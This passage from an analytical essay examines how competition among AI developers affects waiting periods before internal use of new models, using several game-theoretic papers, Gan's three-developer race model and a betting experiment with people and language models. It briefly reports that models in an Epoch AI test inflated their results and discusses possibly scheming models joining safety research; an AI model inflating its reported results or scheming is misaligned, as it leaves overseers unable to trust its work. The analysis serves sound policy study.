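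One objection is that slower delegation loses less time than the loop suggests, because people, chips and experiments still limit the pace of research. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. Suppose half of a laboratory's research time goes on coding and the other half on work that AI cannot speed up. An older model makes coding four times as fast, and a new one makes it eight times as fast. The older model then speeds up research as a whole by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6, and the new one by about 1.78. Staff who wait six weeks for the new model therefore lose 10% of that time, or about four days. If all of their research were coding, they would lose three weeks.

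Anthropic has already run into one such limit because its people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. METR, however, saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times as it learned more. OpenAI's survey also suggests that chips alone don't determine the pace of research, since researchers would then have little reason to give up 30% of their chips to keep their agents.

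Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If he is right and other sources of progress do not make up the difference, each model will add less to research speed than the one before. The gap between the hypothetical developer with a six-week wait and its rival would then level off at some number of weeks. But even a loop too weak to run away can erase a company's lead if that lead is only a few weeks long.

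### How long current leads are

Leads between the top American AI companies are short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Around the end of October, Mowshowitz thought it was clearly the best model on sale, but he would not extend that judgment past the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which were out by late November. If they matched Opus 5.5, Anthropic had led for about two months.

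Developers of open-weight models are also close behind the leaders. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best freely downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, at four months, though in October it found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

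The next table compares three delays with leads of two and three months. A developer that launches late loses the length of the delay. The figures for a waiting period come from the invented case and show the developer's position at the fifth model, after about ten months.

| Delay | Late launch, two-month lead | Late launch, three-month lead | Waiting period, two-month lead | Waiting period, three-month lead |
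|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 25% lost | 17% lost | 20% lost | 13% lost |
| Six weeks | 75% lost | 50% lost | 60% lost | 40% lost |
| Three months | All lost | All lost | All lost | About 70% lost |

A two-week waiting period, the same length as Anthropic's in 2026, looks tolerable even against the shorter lead. A six-week wait would seriously handicap a company whose rivals do not wait, which is relevant to a proposal to require a waiting period by law. The figures for waiting periods depend on each model making research 25% faster. If bottlenecks reduced the loss to 10% of each wait, as in the coding example, a six-week wait would use up 30% of a two-month lead by the fifth model.

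Published comparisons can also miss part of a lead, because they cover only models that outsiders can use, and the models that matter for research are often internal. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, a six-week waiting period would keep the company's researchers about one model behind its newest, and a three-month period would keep them about two behind.

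### When safety research has to wait too

A ban on internal use also slows the research that might show whether the model is aligned. In April 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

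If the model is aligned, a developer that withholds it from AI research loses safety progress as well as capability progress. The developer may then take longer to find a test that could show the model is aligned, and its lead shrinks further with each extra month under the restriction.

A developer could exempt safety research from the waiting period. Staff would use the new model to study alignment and an older one to build the next model. But the two kinds of work overlap, because a better way of supervising a strong model can also help to train its successor. The exemption would also let a model that may be scheming take part in the research meant to catch it. People would have to check that work closely, since both models in Epoch AI's test inflated their results on a task where the researchers could measure the true ones. Safety research often has no such measure, so the checking would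 take up much of the time the exemption was meant to save.

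## Why a race pushes developers to take fewer precautions

Real developers decide how careful to be partly by watching their rivals, unlike the rival in the invented cases so far, which never restricts its models whatever the other developer does. If one company drops an approval rule to protect its lead, the others have a new reason to drop theirs. Researchers have been modelling this process since at least 2013. In their models, competition can leave every developer less careful than it would like to be, but the models differ on how easily developers can get out of this situation.

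### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

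The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster for everyone 30% of the time. The losing teams' precautions do not affect this chance. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

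Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the strongest is ahead of the next by Δ. Call the leader's safety level *a*. The second team can overtake only by accepting a safety level more than Δ lower, so overtaking is worth at most *a* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *a* × (1 − *e*). The second team will therefore overtake if

*a* − Δ > *a* × (1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *a* > Δ / *e*. A leader that takes more precautions than this loses the race, and one that takes fewer runs extra risks for nothing. It settles on Δ / *e*, or on complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

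For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and an enmity of 0.5. If both chose complete safety, the stronger team would win and get a payoff of 1, and the weaker team would get 0.5. But the weaker team can cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8. The stronger team then cuts its safety to retake the lead, the weaker team cuts again, and so on. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. At that point the weaker team expects 0.2 whether it overtakes or lets the leader win. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 60%. The stronger team's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and the weaker team's from 0.5 to 0.2.

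In this model of the race, a developer's lead is what allows it to take precautions. At the same level of enmity, a leader that was 0.5 ahead could take full precautions. Restricting an AI model that was aligned all along therefore does further harm, because the developer uses up part of its lead and can take fewer precautions with the next AI model, which may not be aligned.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

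The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows this average for *µ* = 2, where the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
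| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With more teams, the gap between the two strongest tends to be smaller, averaging 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Enmity makes the second team more willing to take risks, so the leader has to drop more precautions to stay ahead.

Knowing more about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that does not know even its own capability has to choose one safety level for every case. A small cut in safety makes it only slightly more likely to win, but makes a disaster more likely every time it wins. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when all the teams are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often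 than all the teams being weak.

These effects can reverse. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the danger falls from 56% to 42% when teams that knew only their own capability also learn each other's. If skill matters a lot (*µ* = 5) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the danger from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. Today's AI companies are closest to the last column of the table, since they publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products, although they can't see each other's unreleased models.

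The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that each team chooses only once, and that nobody outside the race punishes carelessness. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom on safety, because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for much of the harm they cause. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They also point out that being first is not always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research. If being first is worth little, the pressure to cut precautions largely disappears.

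### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether developers can agree to be careful depends on what each would do if it could count on the others to be careful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, reduces the choice to two options. Its players are countries, but the arithmetic is the same for two companies that can each be cautious or careless.

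The developer that gets to very advanced AI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both are cautious or both are careless, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is cautious, its chance falls to *x*. If either is careless, both also suffer an expected harm of *K* from a system built in a hurry. The next table shows one developer's expected payoff in a hypothetical case where *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%.

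| | The rival is cautious | The rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 1: being cautious | 6 | 3 |
| Shared cost of 1: being careless | 7 | 5 |
| Shared cost of 4: being cautious | 6 | 0 |
| Shared cost of 4: being careless | 4 | 2 |

When the shared cost is 1, each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival is cautious, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival is careless. Both developers are therefore careless and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both were cautious. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to be cautious gives little assurance, because each developer gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it.

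A shared cost of 4 makes the game a *stag hunt*, named after a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Each developer now prefers caution if its rival is cautious (a payoff of 6 rather than 4) and carelessness if its rival is careless (2 rather than 0). Mutual caution is stable once both developers expect it, and so is mutual carelessness.

The switch happens where the shared cost equals what a careless developer gains from a cautious rival. Carelessness raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, and being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the gain is 2. In general the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

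(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *K*

and a stag hunt if *K* is larger. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side sabotages the other: adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

Raising the shared harm never makes caution the better reply to a careless rival. One careless developer is enough to bring the whole harm on both, so the cautious one suffers it anyway and is also less likely to be first. A larger shared harm does reduce how confident a developer must be that its rival will be cautious. In the invented case, where *K* is the size of the shared harm, caution is the better choice if the chance that the rival will be cautious is above 2 / *K*. That is 50% when *K* is 4, and 20% when it is 10. When *K* is below 2, caution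 is the worse choice even if the rival is certain to be cautious. The part of the risk that a developer's speed imposes on others is called the *hazard externality*, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much it contributes to the pressure to race.

Askell and colleagues name trust as one of five things that make cooperation more likely. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the table: a better result when everyone is cautious, a smaller loss for a developer who is cautious when others are not, a smaller gain from exploiting a cautious rival, and a worse result when everyone is careless. They add that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. It therefore matters a good deal which of the two games developers are in.

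*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race is a stag hunt at fairly modest levels of risk. The post says Katja Grace of AI Impacts has also made this point over the years. If the other side pauses, a developer can pause too, in which case nothing happens, or it can build alone and either win or cause a catastrophe. Pausing becomes the better choice once the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad the catastrophe would be. That threshold is 10% if the catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

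People who call AI an arms race usually stress how terrible it would be to lose. In this model, a worse loss makes pausing alone more dangerous, so a developer needs more trust in the other side before pausing. It does not change which game the developers are playing, because neither side loses if both pause.

The weak point is the ratio of 9 or 99. One commenter on the post noted that for an individual leader, building superintelligent AI quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Such a leader might weigh the two outcomes about equally, and then the switch would not come until the probability of catastrophe was near 50%. The heads of the leading companies do not talk like that in public. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every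 competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Those answers fit a stag hunt, although they committed neither man to anything. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### When developers can watch each other slow down

Both games describe a single choice, but developers can change their pace at any time and respond to what they see others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any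 moment, and the risk generally grows the further above the threshold the firm gets.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. The firms' choices depend on the average rate of disaster they would face over the course of the race if both raced.

| Rate of disaster | What happens |
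|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | The firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace |
| Between the two limits | Racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get when both race. Below it, two firms that count only their own profits would rather race even if they could agree not to, though the public might strongly disagree. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival's growth still hurts it. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which favours pacing.

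In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is a half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the rate of disaster is 0.9. Two firms that start level and keep to the safe pace each expect 0.4 for every unit of current profit, against about 0.345 if both race. Fudenberg and Koh then consider a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival draws level. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the rival does next. If the rival also keeps to the safe pace, the danger is over. If the rival races on, the first firm has to start racing again and gets 0.3396, instead of the 0.3448 it would have had by racing throughout.

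A firm gains little by breaking an understanding if its rival sees immediately that it has sped up, but it can gain more if its progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh model hidden progress as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that races in secret gains a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − *g*. If *g* is a half, a four-month lag puts the firm ahead by two months' work at full speed before anyone can respond. If the rate of disaster lies between the two limits, the firms can sustain a safe pace only when the lag is short enough. Such lags do occur; Anthropic, for example, has built models that it has not released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff, could shorten them.

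This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams are safest when they know least, but teams in that paper choose their precautions only once. A leader that knows its rival is close can then respond only by dropping precautions. If teams choose repeatedly, they can also use what they learn about each other to reward restraint and punish cheating. Repeated choice better describes companies that release several models a year.

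More transparency still does not help in every case. *Racing to Ruin* studies firms that stop for good and learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Each also fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. In the paper's numerical example the danger is very high, and the payoffs, in units of current profit, form a stag hunt:

- Both firms stop together: 10.
- A firm races on until it learns that its rival has stopped, then stops too: about 5.5.
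- Both firms race for ever: about 1.2.
- A firm stops and its rival never does: about 0.7.

A firm will join a simultaneous stop if it thinks its rival is at least 9% likely to be willing to stop. If firms can detect each other's actions sooner, racing on until the rival has visibly stopped becomes more attractive, and the required chance rises to about 11%. Some firms with little trust in each other would therefore stop together under slow monitoring but not under somewhat faster monitoring. Once monitoring is fast enough, a firm can risk stopping first and count on a willing rival to follow.

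### If the rival will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players can each deploy an extremely powerful AI system, and the first to do so takes the whole prize *V* after paying a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is misaligned and both players suffer a loss *D*. If the follower gets nothing when the system works, the payoffs are

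leader: (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *D* − *I*

follower: −*p* × *D*.

The term *p* × *D* appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever (1 − *p*) × *V* is more than *I*, however large the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if (1 − *p*) × *V* is more than *I* + *p* × *D*. Tan calls the range between these two conditions the "suicide region".

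Suppose *p* is 20%, *D* is 100 and *I* is 8. A player will deploy first for any prize above 10, but expects to gain only if the prize is above 35. With a prize of 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player prefers to lead. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, players would still deploy for any prize above 10, but they would expect to lose for any prize below 60.

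The prospect of greater shared harm can lead developers to hold back in the RAND model, but never in Tan's. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because Abraham and colleagues study a choice made before the race begins, while Tan's players are already in it. Tan's result assumes that if one player waits, the rival will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting made the rival more likely to wait too, it would offer some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the decision. Tan's model therefore fits a final stage in which a rival is known to be about to deploy. It is less convincing for the months or years before that, when developers can still affect each other's plans.

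### When developers disagree about scheming

In most of these game-theoretic models, the players agree on how dangerous the technology is, but developers of AI models that may already be aligned don't agree on the probability of scheming. The shared cost *K* depends on this probability, so two developers in the same situation can assign different payoffs to the same choices.

Suppose that a scheming model released by either developer would lower each one's payoff by 20. The shared cost is then 20 × *p*, and with the payoffs used earlier, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when *p* passes 10%. A developer that puts *p* at 5% expects a shared cost of 1 and is careless whatever its rival does. Its rival puts *p* at 20%, expects a shared cost of 4, and would be cautious if the first developer were too. But it can predict that the first developer will be careless. Caution would then give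 it a payoff of 0 and carelessness 2, so it drops its restrictions as well. If its estimate of *p* was right, both developers end up with 2 when they could have had 6.

The optimist thus sets the pace for both without persuading anyone that the model is aligned. Askell and colleagues made the general point in 2019 that companies that see less risk see less reason to match a rival's caution, and that more cautious companies come to expect this. A rival that is sure its model is aligned is also hard to distinguish from the type in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops.

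Doubt about a rival's estimate can be enough to make a developer abandon caution. The pessimist will stay cautious only if it sees at least a 50% chance that all the others will too. A single rival that is 80% likely to be cautious meets that threshold. With four such rivals, judging independently, the chance that all of them are cautious is only 41%. If one careless developer does as much damage in this larger group as it does when there are only two developers, the pessimist gives up on caution, even though it thinks each rival is likely to be cautious.

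Better evidence would bring the estimates closer together, but a clean test with a Bayes factor of 2 would still leave the pessimist (at about 11%) above the 10% threshold and the optimist (at under 3%) below it.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, which they named the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take some action alone, and each judges the action's value with some error. The action goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value enough, so it happens more often than it should, and more often still as the group grows. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model was safe to trust, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them made that mistake.

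Competition worsens the unilateralist's curse, although the curse can occur without a race and even among unselfish developers. It gives the developers that judged the risk correctly a reason to copy the one that did not. Competition also weakens a natural remedy, which is for a developer to treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that its own estimate of the risk is too low. A developer can learn little from its rivals' restraint if they have already given it up to keep pace with someone else.

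Tan uses the term more loosely, for developers that race because each trusts only itself to deploy safely. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 20% chance of being misaligned and its rival's has a 30% chance. With *D* at 100, deploying first seems to reduce the world's expected loss by 10, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". That exceeds the deployment cost of 8 in the example above, so the developer would deploy first even if there were no prize. The premium grows with *D*, so among developers that trust their own safety work more than their rivals', those that most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. They cannot all be right that their own company is the safest, and each has a commercial reason to believe it.

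## What one developer's restraint achieves when rivals stay free

Competition pushes developers towards less caution, but a single cautious developer might still reduce the danger. The economist Li Gan estimates this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* for a race between three equally capable developers. If one of them almost stops its capability research, its rivals slow down somewhat, and the danger falls only about a quarter as much as it would if all three stopped.

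### How the three developers race

Each developer in Gan's model divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (which makes its AI more powerful) and safety research (which makes it less likely to cause harm). The race starts when AI can automate the engineering involved in building AI, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and finishes in 18 months. Better AI speeds up the research, so the second half of the progress takes only about three months.

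A developer that cuts its research loses less time than one might expect. Its computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, so a slower developer has more chips when it reaches each later stage. Quadrupling the computing power used for research also only doubles its speed. If a developer gives research a share *x* of its computing power, it finishes after *T* months, where

2<sup>*T*/12</sup> = 1 + √(50% / *x*) × (2<sup>1.5</sup> − 1).

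Halving the share to 25% delays the finish from 18 months to about 22.

The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe may occur. Gan defines a catastrophe as misaligned AI failing disastrously or escaping control. Part of the hazard comes from using powerful AI and adds up month by month. The rest comes from training stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows, and adds up with each gain in capability. Both parts rise with capability and fall as safety knowledge grows. A year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety at each stage, but also spends longer there. At full speed, the chance of a catastrophe during the race is 75%, and three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

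A catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth 3*B* for commercial leadership. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three were level.

### Three reasons to hurry

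Gan defines the *value of a month* as the hazard that one more month of delay would remove. At racing speed it is 8.3%, so if all three developers took a month longer, their chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25% to about 27%. A developer slows down only if the value of a month is higher than what the developer would lose by delaying, and three things add to that loss.

The first cost is discounting. In the model, money loses 0.25% of its value for each month it is delayed. If this were the only cost, developers would keep slowing down until another month of delay removed no more than 0.25% of hazard.

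Each developer counts only the danger to its own business, which is a third of the total. Because of this hazard externality, delay has to remove three times as much hazard, or 0.75%, before a developer finds it worthwhile.

Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points to the bar, because a developer that takes a month longer is less likely to win. The bar is then about 8.3%, 33 times what it would be under a common rule. A common rule that slows all three developers equally doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, and it reflects the danger to everyone.

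The next table shows how fast developers would go with and without these pressures. The 37 months come from the formula above.

| | Share spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

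A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. How much of that reduction comes from removing the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the total. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger also gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that danger.

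The split changes if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality matters more than the contest.

Few governments or companies would accept a 69-month race. If a common rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, it could at best cut research to 7.7% of computing power and the risk to 47%.

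### When one developer slows down alone

Gan then fixes one developer's research at a low level and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three held to the restrained share | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

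Most of the benefit comes from making the restrained developer's own research safer. That research creates a third of the hazard, and removing nearly all of that third would by itself cut the risk from 75% to about 61%. The rivals also slow down, which lowers the risk to 57%. Each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and proportionally less to gain from another month's head start.

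Rivals would not always respond this way. If the prize were worth less than 3*B*, a small slowdown by one developer would make the other two speed up. At exactly 3*B*, the value Gan chose, a very small slowdown would not change their speed.

The restrained developer's loss can be calculated from the payoffs in Gan's model, though Gan gives no figure for it. A developer that cuts its research to 0.06% finishes after 69 months, about 49 months behind its rivals. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Because it is also more likely to survive, its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles.

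Those payoffs leave out the money a developer earns from customers during the race. The restrained developer would have almost 95% of its computing power free to serve them, up from 45%, so its true loss could be smaller. But it would be selling increasingly outdated models, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent ones.

A pledge by all three developers to keep to the common pace would not last without enforcement. At that pace, another month of delay removes only 0.25% of the hazard, and a competing developer would need it to remove 8.3% before agreeing to wait.

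A lone developer has more influence in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, where only the most advanced firm creates danger. When the hazard is high enough, the leader gains from briefly moving at the safe pace even if its rival never slows down, because avoiding the danger matters more to it than losing ground.

Which model fits better depends on whether AI slightly behind the leader's could also cause a catastrophe. The leading companies' AI systems are only a few months apart, so if one company's is capable enough to be dangerous, its rivals' soon will be too. In that case, Gan's assumption that every developer adds to the danger seems closer to the truth.

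If a leading developer pauses, its rivals may take longer to catch up than the time by which they trailed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one six months behind the other. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, this help fades as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Rival companies with similar resources are probably closer to this case.

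The timing of the slowdown matters too. In the same model, a waiting period that applies only to the leader lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the risk for the world as a whole. It slows the leader most near the end of the race, so the follower can catch up when both have very powerful AI. Requiring minimum shares of computing power to go to customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly over the race.

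### Shared findings and the White House Accord

Developers in Gan's model would slow down without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would then share a single frontier, so nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also move everyone closer to the danger, raising the hazard and bringing forward the payoff in the same proportion, so each developer would face the same trade-off as under a common rule. Average research would fall to 0.06% of computing power.

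This result depends on complete and immediate publication. A developer that publishes late has a head start until then, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to rush that research. Foreign rivals can also read the findings, which Gan leaves out of the model. The result is therefore a weak argument for any one company to publish more. A company that published alone would give its rivals its discoveries and get none of theirs.

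In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before by finishing a month earlier. Audits might make developers spend more on safety. If all three developers in Gan's model raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but they would also raise their research share to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%.

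Audits might instead make safety research more productive. A 25% gain would lower the risk to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But they would respond by racing harder, which would bring the risk back to 66%.

These figures probably exaggerate how much developers would speed up. A developer that spends 75% of its computing power on research and 25% on safety has none left for customers. The model doesn't penalize this, but it would ruin a real company. The model also has no way for an audit to slow a developer down, whereas the Accord would affect speed if an auditor's findings persuaded a company to keep a suspicious AI model out of its research. It is safer to conclude that the Accord doesn't remove the reward for going faster.

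### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are assumptions about a scenario. Gan took the three companies, the 18 months and the 75% risk from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that offered such figures "for the sake of example". Gan set how quickly safety knowledge grows using the proposals' estimate that strict safety rules could cut the risk to about 40%.

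Gan also assumed that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on research, then made the contest just strong enough for them to choose that share. The 18-month race is therefore an input, while the 69 months under a common rule are a result. The strength of the contest rests on the inference that developers who race this fast despite a 75% chance of ruin must be heavily rewarded for speed. Real developers might instead race because they think the danger is much smaller.

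When the danger is small, the model cannot produce the 50% share at any contest strength. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers past that share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5–10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed race, so the risk in such a race should be higher, but it could still be close to 11.8%.

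The fit also fails if the race takes less than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, and a developer can avoid much of it by hurrying. In a nine-month race, a developer whose rivals spend 50% on research does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. The fit also fails if safety knowledge grows too slowly or if the hazard comes mostly from having AI in use.

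These failures limit how much we can conclude from the exact percentages. But restraint by one developer has a limited effect for a simpler reason. If three developers contribute equally to the danger, one of them can remove only its own third, plus whatever the others remove because they follow its example or face one less competitor.

### How people play the race

Gan assumes that developers calculate perfectly, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified race for money. Each person ran an imaginary company that competed with one other company. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis included 338.

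In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They split 4 points in proportion to their speed, and anyone who chose Safe lost 1 point. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

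A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers did not.

Racing could be tempting even when always choosing Unsafe carries a 90% risk of a setback. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

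From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people behaved differently than their original theory predicted.

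The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the concern that if one developer drops its restrictions, others may follow, even if none of them enjoys taking risks.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

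Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much competition contributed to the risk-taking. It also left out harm to others, since a winner's setback did not hurt the loser. A developer that releases a scheming model may harm its rivals and the public, and people might be more or less careful when others share the damage.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave seven language models the same game that people played, with the same payoffs and risks. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

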